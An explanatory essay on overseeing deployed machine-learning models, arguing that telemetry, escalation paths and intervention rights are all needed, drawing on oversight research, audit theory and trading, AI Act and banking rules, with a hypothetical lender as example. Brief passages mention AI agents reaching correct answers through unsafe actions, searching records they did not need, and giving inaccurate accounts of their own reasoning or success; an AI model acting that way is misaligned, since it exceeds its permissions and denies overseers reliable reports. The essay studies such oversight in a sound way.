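# Telemetry, escalation and the right to intervene in the oversight of deployed machine-learning models

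## What overseeing a deployed model involves

Overseeing a deployed machine-learning model means watching what it does while people rely on it, and changing or stopping it when it goes wrong. Banks use such models to decide who receives a loan and which payments to hold as possible fraud, and online shops use them to rank products. Engineers share the oversight with a risk function, whose staff are separate from the people who build and use the model. These staff set limits on the model's risk and challenge its use. In banking, the practice of listing, validating, monitoring and limiting the use of models is called model risk management.

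A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose settings a computer has learned from past data. A credit model, for example, takes facts about an applicant and returns an estimated chance of default. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, distinguishes the model from the system around it, which includes the data feeds, the code that turns raw records into inputs, the servers, the application that uses the model's output and the people who run them. The model is often a small part of the whole, and much of the operational risk lies elsewhere in the system, so whoever oversees the model has to watch the system too. Even with a sound credit model, a lender can reject good applicants because a data supplier has changed the format of an income field.

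### How a model differs from ordinary software

Ordinary software often breaks visibly, as when a page fails to load or a program stops and logs an error. A machine-learning system can keep returning technically valid answers while its accuracy or fairness gets worse, as Naveed and colleagues describe. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), which draws on focus groups with 37 practitioners in six organisations, two of them banks, calls this failing silently, meaning that the system makes wrong decisions without crashing. One common cause is drift, a change after release in a model's inputs or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Felipe Almeida, writing on the engineering blog of the digital bank Nubank, warns that neither drift nor a broken input will trigger an error message, although the predictions will probably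 be worthless. In the survey *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025), participants were asked for their five main problems with models in production, and 19 chose silent failure while 9 chose adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a model. The numbers are small, but they suggest that practitioners know the problem well.

A hypothetical lender runs 300 models, one of which approves or refuses 5,000 loan applications a day. About 2% of its decisions, or 100 a day, are wrong, meaning that a careful reviewer with the full file would reverse them. Then the error rate rises to 4%, and the model makes 200 wrong decisions a day. Nothing crashes, and the extra 100 decision letters look like the mistaken ones the lender was already sending. A single wrongly refused applicant doesn't prove that the model has a fault, because the lender always expected some wrong refusals.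 Staff can detect the rise in the error rate only by counting errors across many decisions.

The invented lender can count its model's wrong decisions in two ways. Reviewers re-check 50 decisions each day, one in every hundred, so on average they would find one wrong decision a day before the fault and two a day after it. The lender can also wait for the outcome label, the correct answer or result that becomes known later and that staff can use to score the model's output. For a loan, the label is whether the borrower repays, and defaults become known only after about a year. By then, a model that runs every day will have made about 36,500 more wrong decisions than usual. Refused applicants will have no label, because they never receive a loan to repay. Practitioners in three of the seven sessions that Leest and colleagues held had met the same obstacle. Because of the system's own actions,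 their teams could not see the outcomes they needed to judge it.

Generative models, which produce text, images or other content, add a further difficulty because the same input can produce different outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes each choice as a weighted random draw controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the model should always take the most likely token, and so give the same answer to the same question, but in practice it may not. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got an identical result each time, so the chip's arithmetic alone does not explain the variation. The answers vary because of how servers group requests into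 batches. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, describes another of the company's tests, in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched once the engineers used software whose results do not depend on the batch. According to the same paper, settings that enforce repeatability reduce a server's throughput by about a third, and hosted services do not guarantee repeatability.

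Repeating a customer's question is a poor way for a reviewer to investigate a bad answer, because the second answer may be fine. A model's individual outputs can vary even when its overall success rate is steady. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same task. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid results changed between runs for 10 of the task's 43 requirements. Three runs of one model on one task prove little in general.

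An agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions through software tools over several steps. Staff can't judge an agent by its final answer alone because, as Naveed and colleagues point out, it can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action. Staff who see only the answer would count that run as a success.

### Approval before release and oversight in use

Most organisations that take model risk seriously test a model before they release it. In banking, validation generally comes before a model's first use, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes. But such tests take place mostly in controlled settings, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, stresses that these settings cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Customers, data suppliers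 and the economy also keep changing after the test.

Runtime governance is the oversight of a model while it is in use. It is separate from approval, which assesses the model only at sign-off. The invented credit model could have passed every test with an error rate of 2% and begun to drift six months later, and its approval file, though still accurate for the date it was signed, would not show the drift.

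Runtime governance still depends on the earlier work. According to Naveed and colleagues, monitoring starts from a definition of expected behaviour, a baseline for comparison and a range of acceptable values. Without the 2% baseline, the lender could not have identified 4% as a change.

### Who builds, uses, validates and audits

Large organisations divide the work on models among several groups. Developers build a model and business staff use it. Validators, who should be independent enough to criticise the model, test whether it performs as intended. Internal auditors check whether the organisation follows its own arrangements and whether they work.

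Many firms describe this division as the "three lines", after a scheme that the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' international professional body, introduced in 2013. The current version dates from 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, summarises the roles:

- The first line is management and operating staff, who own and manage risk in their daily work. A model's developers and users normally belong here.
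- The second line is specialist staff who provide expertise, guidance, monitoring and challenge. The risk function sits here, usually with the validators.
- The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance and advice and takes no management decisions.

In its 2020 version of the three lines model, the IIA explained that the lines are roles and that one department may hold more than one of them. It left responsibility for managing risk with the business. It also said that risk staff are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to, because their advice and challenge form part of management's decisions.

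The scope of the risk function's role is disputed. Norman Marks (2026), in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, rejects the idea that risk staff "oversee" the business and calls their work decision support. The division of labour may be even less clear with AI. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) notes that it is not always clear who is responsible for managing AI risk, and proposes the three lines as a way to assign the work.

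On either reading, expertise, support, monitoring and challenge do not include the power to stop a model. The Federal Reserve comes closer by describing effective challengers as people with the standing and influence to bring about change, but they still need someone else to agree. If the invented lender wants its risk function to be able to halt the credit model, it has to grant that power separately.

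### Telemetry, signal flow and intervention rights

Telemetry is data that a running system sends out about its inputs, outputs, versions, actions and condition. O'Reilly's *The State of Modern Observability*, a book chapter for software engineers, compares a system without telemetry to a black box. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for producing such data, defines the related term observability as the ability to understand a system's internal state by examining its outputs. The invented lender's telemetry would include the details of each application as the model received them, the score, the decision, the time and the model version.

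A signal is a measurement or report that gives a reason to think a model is not behaving as intended. For the invented lender, it might be a week in which reviewers find 14 wrong decisions when they would expect seven. Signal flow is the route a signal takes from the system that produces it to a person or mechanism able to act on it. Organisations often set out part of that route as an escalation path, which is the written order in which people learn of a signal, with time limits and conditions for passing it upward. A signal may not follow the written path if, for example, the first person on the list has left the firm. Some organisations have not settled on a path at all. At a workshop that Rao and colleagues report on, a participant found it unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly.

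An intervention right is the recognised authority to restrict, change or stop a model in use, together with the technical access to do so. Someone with only one of these does not have the right. For example, a risk officer may have the board's authorisation to stop the credit model but have to ask the lending department's engineers to do it, or an engineer may be able to shut the model down but face discipline for doing so.

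An intervention right also covers more than an override, which is a human decision that replaces a single output. If the invented lender overrides one mistaken refusal, 199 other wrong decisions from that day remain. A kill switch, a tested means of stopping a model or all its actions at once, would stop the model's wrong decisions, but 5,000 new applications will still arrive the next morning. The lender therefore also needs a fallback, the process that does the model's work when the model is restricted or off. That might be an older model, or staff who decide the most urgent cases by hand.

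### The claim under test

On this view, an organisation oversees a deployed model only if it has telemetry, signal flow and intervention rights, and a policy document by itself supplies none of them. If the invented lender lacks telemetry, its reviewers have no reliable record from which to draw their sample of 50 decisions. If it has the records but no signal flow, the reviewers' tally may double in a spreadsheet that nobody with authority opens. If the tally reaches a risk officer who has no intervention right, the officer can write a memorandum but cannot stop the model from making another 100 extra errors the next day.

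The lender may well have a policy requiring staff to monitor every model and suspend any that fails. The board may use that policy to grant the risk officer authority, which is part of an intervention right. But adopting the policy does not create a log, appoint anyone to read it or give the officer access to the server.

Oversight requires telemetry, escalation and the right to intervene, but having all three does not guarantee success. A lender could have them and still fail because it set its alarm threshold too high or gave the kill switch to someone who was afraid to use it. A firm that reliably caught and corrected faulty models while lacking one of the three would refute the claim that all are necessary.

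Customer complaints can expose a fault without any telemetry, but they would work badly for the hypothetical lender. Applicants seldom know that a refusal was mistaken, and those the model wrongly approves have little reason to complain. Complaints might work much better in businesses where customers can see at once that an answer is wrong.

If "oversight" just means noticing and correcting faults, then by definition it requires some means of doing both. It is harder to establish whether organisations can manage in practice without telemetry, escalation and a right to intervene, and whether those that rely on approvals and written rules miss faults. Naveed and colleagues come close to saying that all three are necessary when they conclude that effective monitoring depends on assigned responsibilities, escalation procedures and the ability to act, as well as on accurate detection. However,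 they draw that conclusion from earlier studies, and researchers in the field have tested little of their own advice. Of the 78 sources in the review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

The evidence on the claim includes conceptual argument, law and supervisory guidance, engineering practice, statistics, operating procedures, experiments on human supervisors, surveys and case reports. These have to be read together because a law can show what an authority demands but not whether it works, an experiment may isolate one human weakness but outside any real firm, and a case report usually describes a failure but not the failures that someone prevented.

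## Arguments about what written policy can and cannot do

Researchers in philosophy, psychology, law and computer science have tried to define what a person needs to oversee an AI system well. Their answer has much in common with telemetry and intervention rights. It also shows that not every organisation needs an escalation path.

### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk. They propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

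- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, how to intervene and what an intervention would cause.
- Self-control: the person can choose a course of action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests.

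Sterz and colleagues adopt an account of moral responsibility on which a person is responsible for an outcome if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On this account, an organisation can't make someone responsible for a model just by naming them in a policy. In the drone-crash experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

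Causal power corresponds closely to an intervention right. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a broken stop button. The invented lender's risk officer has a pseudo-option if engineers routinely ignore the officer's shutdown requests. But causal power does not require recognised authority. An engineer who would face discipline for shutting down the credit model has no intervention right, but does have causal power, because an unattractive option is still a real one.

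Telemetry provides only part of epistemic access. The risk officer might see that the error rate has doubled and still not know whether the older model kept as a fallback would do better. Sterz and colleagues suggest that training, expertise in the task and explanations of the system's outputs would help provide that kind of knowledge.

The definition concerns a single person, so none of its four conditions covers signal flow. In a small firm, one engineer may notice a fault and stop the model within minutes, with no escalation path. At the invented lender, the reviewers know about the errors and the risk officer has the power to act, so neither meets all four conditions alone. An escalation path brings the reviewers' knowledge to the officer. It is necessary only when different people hold the knowledge and the power, but this will usually be so in any organisation with a separate risk function.

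Someone with good data and a working kill switch may still fail if they lack self-control or fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, whose job is so uneventful that their mind wanders. They also describe a hiring manager who must guard against unfairness while inviting only the candidates who look best. The invented lender would create a similar conflict if it gave the kill switch to a head of lending whose bonus depends on the number of loans. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to job design, accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. It suggests that work that motivates people could at least make good intentions more likely.

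The definition is persuasive partly because it is close to a truism. Nobody can reliably reduce a risk they cannot affect. Its difficult terms are "sufficient" and "fitting", which Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave vague so that the definition suits many settings. They do not say how much knowledge or power is enough, and they leave much of the question of which measures help to empirical research.

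### Reviewing decisions after the fact

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, which people often confuse. Control is operational and takes place before or during a system's use, as when software blocks a forbidden action or an operator shuts the system down. Oversight, which they define more narrowly than most writers do, consists of policy and management work or review after the fact. They use "supervision" to cover both control and oversight.

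Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight often finds failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight can prevent a failure only through a control. For instance, an automatic alert about unusual behaviour prevents nothing until someone responds by using a control.

Suppose the invented lender's risk function monitors the credit model only through a monthly report, and the error rate doubles the day after one report arrives. By the next report, 30 days later, the model will have made about 3,000 extra wrong decisions. The lender could still offer loans to some of the wrongly refused applicants, but it will already have paid out the loans it should have refused. Manheim and Homewood make the same point about banks, which can reverse some fraudulent payments if they catch them in time.

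Manheim and Homewood see value in reviewing failures after the fact, even when nobody can undo the harm. Review can give managers a reason to be careful, keep a failure from recurring and warn other firms. These benefits depend on detecting the failure, and Manheim and Homewood warn that firms have an incentive not to look very hard for failures.

The distinction is less sharp for a model that makes thousands of decisions a day. If reviewers examine Monday's loan decisions on Monday night and the risk officer suspends the model before Tuesday morning, the review protects Tuesday's applicants, though not Monday's. A risk function can therefore prevent harm by reviewing past decisions, provided it does so soon enough and someone can act on what it finds. When a system can do harm faster than a person can react, the organisation needs limits that software enforces.

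Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure of supervision for organisations that have nothing better:

coverage × detection × remediation

Coverage is the share of failures that the checks can reach, detection is the share of those that the checks find, and remediation is the share of detected failures that someone corrects. The invented lender's reviewers re-check 1% of decisions. If they recognise every wrong decision in their sample and staff can correct half of them, the lender corrects 0.5% of its wrong decisions (1% × 100% × 50%), or one of the 200 that the faulty model makes each day.

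If any of the three factors is zero, the product is zero, which is the claim under test expressed as arithmetic. Coverage and detection depend largely on telemetry, and remediation requires a signal to reach someone who can act. But the formula treats each failure separately, so it understates the effect of checking a sample. If a check on 1% of decisions reveals the rise in errors and leads the risk officer to suspend the model, it prevents all of the model's later errors.

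### How policy and practice come apart

Sociologists had an explanation for unused policies long before organisations wrote any about AI. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguish an organisation's daily work from its formal structure, which comprises its offices and departments and the goals and policies that link them. They argue that many organisations adopt formal structures because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as signs of a proper organisation, whereas earlier theories held that organisations build them to coordinate complicated work. Adoption brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves.

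General rules often fit particular work badly, and an organisation that checked its work closely against them would create a public record of its own failures. Meyer and Rowan describe a common response, decoupling, in which the organisation keeps its formal structure but lets the work go on separately. Managers leave the work to professionals, set vague goals and keep performance data out of sight. In one of their examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. Inspection becomes ceremonial because thorough inspection might uncover something damaging and implies that colleagues are not acting in good faith. Boards, accrediting agencies and government bodies also avoid looking closely.

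Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud. Staff in a decoupled organisation may work hard to make things run well informally. At the invented lender, the monitoring committee named in the policy might never meet, even though a conscientious engineer checks the credit model every morning. The policy would then be a poor guide to what happens at the lender. The engineer's checks would be better than nothing, but they would end when the engineer left.

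Where customers can easily judge an organisation's output, Meyer and Rowan expect efficiency to matter more and the gap between structure and work to be smaller. An online shop whose ranking model fails may see its sales fall within days. A lender gets no such feedback on applicants whom its model wrongly refuses, so on this theory its credit policy is more likely to become a formality.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, describes a related problem with auditing. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) traces the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, in medicine, teaching and the environment as well as finance, to political demands for accountability and control. Power argues that these demands fit poorly with what audits can do, and that audits impose their own values, often harming the audited organisation. According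 to notes on his work from Cnam's *Séminaire "Philosophie et Management"*, a French seminar, auditing has grown mainly through the checking of systems. An auditor who checks only systems could confirm that the invented lender has a monitoring policy, a committee and signed minutes without re-examining a single loan.

Other scholars dispute how far this account holds. Maltby (2007) rejects the thesis, as the title *There is no such thing as an audit society* makes clear. Power has also qualified and developed it, arguing in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) that auditing does not inherently undermine an organisation's values and may strengthen them. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power answers critics with a model of how the audit trail itself shapes organisations.

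Applied to AI, these theories suggest that organisations will adopt policies quickly once regulators and customers expect them, that different firms' policies will look alike while their practice varies, and that few firms will collect data on whether their policies work. These are extrapolations, since Meyer and Rowan were writing in the 1970s about bodies such as schools and hospitals. The theories also give reason to doubt that telemetry will solve the problem, because a firm can buy a monitoring dashboard for the same reason that it adopts a policy, without anyone having to look at either.

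### When an oversight rule protects a bad system

A policy that nobody follows may do harm if it persuades people that a system is safe. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, makes this argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithmic decisions. They assume that people can do this work, although the evidence suggests they can't. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Agencies gain a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong the blame can fall on the frontline operator.

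Green has continued to make the practical argument in comments to the *Financial Times* about Google's Gmail service, where reviewers have many cases and tight schedules (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Gaube, Langer and colleagues share part of his concern in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), warning of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

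The argument depends on two factual premises. The first is that human reviewers miss too many errors, which experiments on people who supervise models can test. The second is that the promise of human review leads agencies to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have rejected. If agencies would have adopted the same algorithms anyway, even a weak reviewer might reduce the harm a little. Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence on human oversight mixed and caution against dismissing oversight before researchers have settled what makes it effective.

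Green's remedy is to shift the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification, and the agency would have to monitor the algorithm in use. Manheim and Homewood similarly think developers and companies must argue that their supervision is sufficient for the risk, not just state that there is a human in the loop.

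If the burden of proof shifted, the hypothetical lender's lending department would have to do more than promise that reviewers will check the credit model. It might have to plant known errors in the reviewers' daily sample and report how many they found, or show how long a trial shutdown took. A private firm holds no public vote on its models, so its board or supervisor would have to take the public's place.

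Green is mainly concerned with people who review decisions case by case. A risk function that monitors error rates across thousands of decisions has a different task, so failures in individual review do not prove that it will fail too. Green also accepts the use of documents. His own remedy relies on approval before use and on a written justification, which he wants to contain evidence.

### The case for starting with a document

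The document-first view is that an organisation should begin with a written policy because telemetry means little without one. The invented lender can learn from its logs that 4% of its decisions are wrong, but it needs a policy to judge whether 4% is too many. If it had chosen to accept a 5% error rate in return for faster decisions, 4% would be within its limits. Even to count the errors, the lender must first agree on what makes a decision wrong.

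Gaube and colleagues support much of this view. They define monitoring as observation against benchmarks, such as performance thresholds set in advance, legal standards or professional norms. They add that an organisation has to assign people to oversight and train them, because oversight does not arise by accident. Manheim and Homewood likewise argue that setting up a control in advance requires defining, at least implicitly, what the system may and may not do. They want teams to start designing supervision when they set a system's requirements, and they offer a form for recording the design. The form covers the risks each method addresses, the people involved, the conditions under which the method works, how it can fail and how it will be reviewed.

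A written threshold also helps when people disagree. Suppose the invented lender has none, and its risk officer wants to suspend the credit model at an error rate of 4%. The head of lending, who would lose business, can reply that 4% is normal for the season. If both had agreed on a 3% limit before the fault began, that argument would be much harder to make. The policy would also specify who owns the model and whether the officer may stop it over the head of lending's objection.

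This is a strong case for agreeing in advance, but it does not show that a document is enough, or even that the document must come first. A lender that wrote its threshold before measuring its usual error rate would be guessing. Some faults, such as approving the same loan twice, need no threshold. Even so, telemetry, escalation and a right to intervene provide oversight only if the people involved share some standard for judging the model, and in a large organisation they will usually have to write it down.

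### What measurement can distort

Some writers put much more weight on the technical record. Morgan (2026) proposes a "governance control stack" in which firms prove compliance through version records, decision logs and monitoring data instead of declarations. A supporter of this approach can point out that a log of last night's decisions is much harder to keep up as a formality than a promise to monitor them. But Morgan's design is conceptual and has not been tested in a working organisation. Its lowest governance layer also includes the firm's policies, so the design relies on documents more than the contrast with declarations suggests.

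The main objection is that people manage what they can easily measure and neglect what matters more. Manheim and Homewood list excessive focus on easily tested failures as one way that checks before release go wrong, and checks on deployed models could go wrong in the same way. The invented lender can easily chart how quickly its model responds and how many borrowers default. If a fault makes the model too strict, defaults may fall because only the safest applicants receive loans. The chart would show an improvement while the lender wrongly refused more people each day.

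Sometimes a system's own actions produce misleading data. Manheim and Homewood cite predictive policing, where feedback can hide errors. If a model sends more patrols to one district, officers will record more crime there, and those records will seem to confirm the model's prediction. If the prediction was wrong, collecting more of the same data would not expose the mistake.

Logging can also turn into surveillance. *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (Power, 2022) describes the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance as increasingly blurred. A record detailed enough to reconstruct a loan decision contains the applicant's income and debts, and privacy law limits how much of this a firm may keep. Such records may also show how long each reviewer spent on a file and how often each disagreed with the model.

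Monitoring reviewers could make their work worse or better. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if they doubt they can justify changing it. They also expect accountability to make some people more attentive. The effect may depend largely on whether the lender uses the records to find faults in the model or to rank its staff.

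### What evidence could check

Most of these arguments rest on reasoning and examples, but each has consequences that researchers could look for in real organisations.

| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues | Overseers who lack power, knowledge, attention or motive let more harm through | Overseers who lack one of these do just as well |
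| Control and oversight, from Manheim and Homewood | Staff who only review past decisions repair some harm but do not prevent the first of it | Firms with review alone suffer no more initial harm than firms with live controls |
| Decoupling, from Meyer and Rowan | AI policies look alike across firms while monitoring varies, and few firms measure whether their policies work | Firms that adopt a policy soon change their logs, staffing and access to match |
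| Audit as ritual, from Power | Auditors confirm that procedures exist and overlook failing models | Firms under audit find and correct faults sooner than similar firms without one |
| Green's argument about oversight rules | Agencies adopt weaker algorithms when a rule promises human review, and reviewers miss many of the errors | Reviewers catch most serious errors, or the rule has no effect on what agencies adopt |
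| The document-first view | Firms with agreed thresholds and owners act sooner on the same signal | Firms without them act just as soon |
| The objection to telemetry-first governance | Faults that firms measure become rarer while others persist, and reviewers override less when they must explain themselves | Both kinds of fault become rarer, and reviewers override as readily as before |

Researchers could investigate these questions by introducing a known, harmless fault into a model's records and timing how long the organisation takes to notice it, tell someone with authority and respond. This would be a better test than counting reported incidents, which can't settle the questions because a firm may report very few whether its oversight is excellent or it never looks for problems.

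## What laws and supervisors require

Since 2018, European law has required investment firms to keep records of what their trading algorithms do, raise alerts within seconds and be able to cancel orders at once. Newer rules and guidance on AI include many of the same measures, but they are less exact about who may stop a model and how soon, and most are not binding.

### Automated trading

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers firms that use algorithms to trade in financial markets, whether or not the algorithms use machine learning. A faulty algorithm can do great damage within minutes, as one did at the American firm Knight Capital in 2012.

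The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU. In the UK version, a firm must know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order it sends to a market. For each material change to its trading software, it must record the date, what changed, who made the change and who approved it. It must also compare its own trading logs with records from markets, brokers and other outside parties. This comparison is useful because a fault can corrupt a firm's log as well as its trades.

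The trader in charge of the algorithm must watch the trading as it happens, and so must the risk function or a separate control team that does not report to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. The firm must also periodically test its emergency contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in time. With such a test, a firm can find out before an emergency if the first person on its escalation path has left.

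*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* uses the term "kill functionality" for a firm's ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Compliance staff must at all times have either direct access to this function or contact with someone who has it. The firm needs a policy on when to use it, arrangements for shutting down the algorithm itself and a fallback for managing the orders and positions that remain. The shutdown must not disrupt the market. Every year, the firm must test the whole arrangement and check that its systems and controls can cope with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

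Some interventions are automatic. Before releasing an algorithm, a firm sets limits on the number and value of its orders, the positions it may build up and the markets it may use. Software blocks orders outside set price limits. If an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a preset number of times, the system disables itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A firm may send an order its controls have blocked only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified the request and a designated person has authorised it.

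The regulation's time limits are uneven:

| Task | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Alert staff to unanticipated trading | Within five seconds of the event |
| Act on that alert | As soon as possible |
| Alert staff to possible market manipulation | By the start of the next trading day, or by its end if the process is partly manual |
| Test emergency contact procedures | Periodically |
| Test shutdown and continuity arrangements | Every year |
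| Validate the algorithms and the way the firm governs them | Every year |

A firm must produce an alert within five seconds, but the regulation sets no fixed time for acting on it. The preamble says only that firms should act as soon as possible, allowing for a reasonable level of efficiency and expense. The regulation also does not specify how large a loss, or how many strange orders, would oblige a firm to use the kill functionality. Staff who monitor trading must "initiate remedial action where necessary", which might mean shutting down the algorithm or asking the trader to do so. A compliance officer who can contact the person holding the kill switch, but has no access to it, depends on that person's agreement to use it.

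The five-second rule would also work badly for lending. It suits faults that appear in a single event, such as a burst of orders. The invented lender's credit model makes a decision about every 17 seconds, so an alert within five seconds would arrive before the next decision, but one decision cannot show that the error rate has risen from 2% to 4%. For the lender, a time limit would have to start when reviewers had checked enough decisions to recognise the change.

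### Which newer texts are binding

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its most detailed duties for what it calls high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed under its own name, and others fall on the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own credit model is both. A firm that neglects these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

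The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

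American banks have guidance on models rather than binding rules. SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve issued with two other bank regulators on 17 April 2026, is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. But a footnote adds that they may act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. To act on a missing monitoring plan, a supervisor would therefore have to connect it to such a violation or practice.

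SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly. It covers a statistical model that forecasts deposits but not an agent that sends payment instructions, even though the agent could quickly do more harm. Under the guidance, banks should rely on their own risk management and governance practices for systems it excludes. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), said that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's handbook booklet on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

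The Reserve Bank of India released a detailed draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), for comment in June. It covered banks, other lenders and credit information companies. The final version, issued on 3 December, is looser. According to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*, it sets no implementation date and lets each firm adapt the principles to its size, its models and their risks. Boards remain accountable for how their firms use models, including models bought from others.

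The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, cannot issue binding rules. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report published in June, the FSB offers a "menu" of 12 practices and states that it does not intend to set an international standard. It published the final version on 15 October. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is also voluntary.

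Non-binding texts may still influence firms. A board might follow the FSB's practices because it expects its national supervisor to ask about them. But a risk officer who wants the power to stop a model could not rely on any of these documents in a dispute with the head of lending, and would have to point to the firm's own policy.

### What firms must record

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their working life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, the Act lists what the logs must contain at minimum, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for credit models, so the provider must work out which events are relevant.

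Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, and financial firms must keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. The invented lender learns of defaults only after about a year. If it deleted its logs after six months, it could no longer connect a default with the inputs and model version behind the loan, so a careful lender would keep them longer than the minimum.

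Banking guidance covers inventories of models in more detail than logs of their decisions. The Federal Reserve describes a model inventory as common industry practice and asks that it contain enough information to understand the risks. In a stricter draft, the Reserve Bank of India proposed that lenders not use any model missing from their inventory. Each entry should name the model's owner, developer, validator and approver, its risk tier, and the other models it depends on. Lenders should also log every change, version and approval.

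The hypothetical lender's risk officer could use such an inventory to find out whom to call about any of its 300 models, but not to detect that one had started to make twice as many mistakes. The lender would need telemetry on individual decisions for that, which neither text specifies. The Federal Reserve asks banks to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, so they must keep both, but it lets each bank choose the data and the frequency of monitoring reports.

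The most detailed list of records to keep is for agents. The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms give each agent its own identifier and document the steps it takes. The record may include the agent's stated reasoning at each point where it acts alone, the data and tools it used, the final result, and its own account of whether it succeeded. Reviewers could then see, for example, that an agent had searched customer records it did not need. The record of data and tools is probably more reliable than the agent's stated reasoning, which may be wrong.

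The Reserve Bank of India draft also said that firms should periodically review human decisions, interventions, overrides, incidents and near misses. Including near misses is valuable because a firm that records only actual harm learns nothing from the faults its staff caught by luck.

### Who must hear of a fault

Under the AI Act, a provider must run a monitoring system that collects data on how its AI system performs after sale. A deployer must monitor the AI system according to the provider's instructions and pass on relevant information. If the deployer has reason to think the AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the public authority without undue delay and suspend use of the system.

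The provider must report a serious incident to the authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or involves widespread violations of the law. The provider must report sooner if it establishes before the deadline that the system probably caused the incident.

The time limit for reporting starts only when a firm becomes aware of the incident, so a provider with poor telemetry may meet every deadline because it rarely learns of anything to report. Manheim and Homewood's warning that firms have an incentive not to look very hard applies here, although the separate duty to monitor should limit the problem. Many faults will also fall outside the definition of a serious incident, which covers death and serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical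 infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the invented lender's error rate doubled, the extra refusals would probably not count unless they broke a law protecting fundamental rights, such as one against discrimination.

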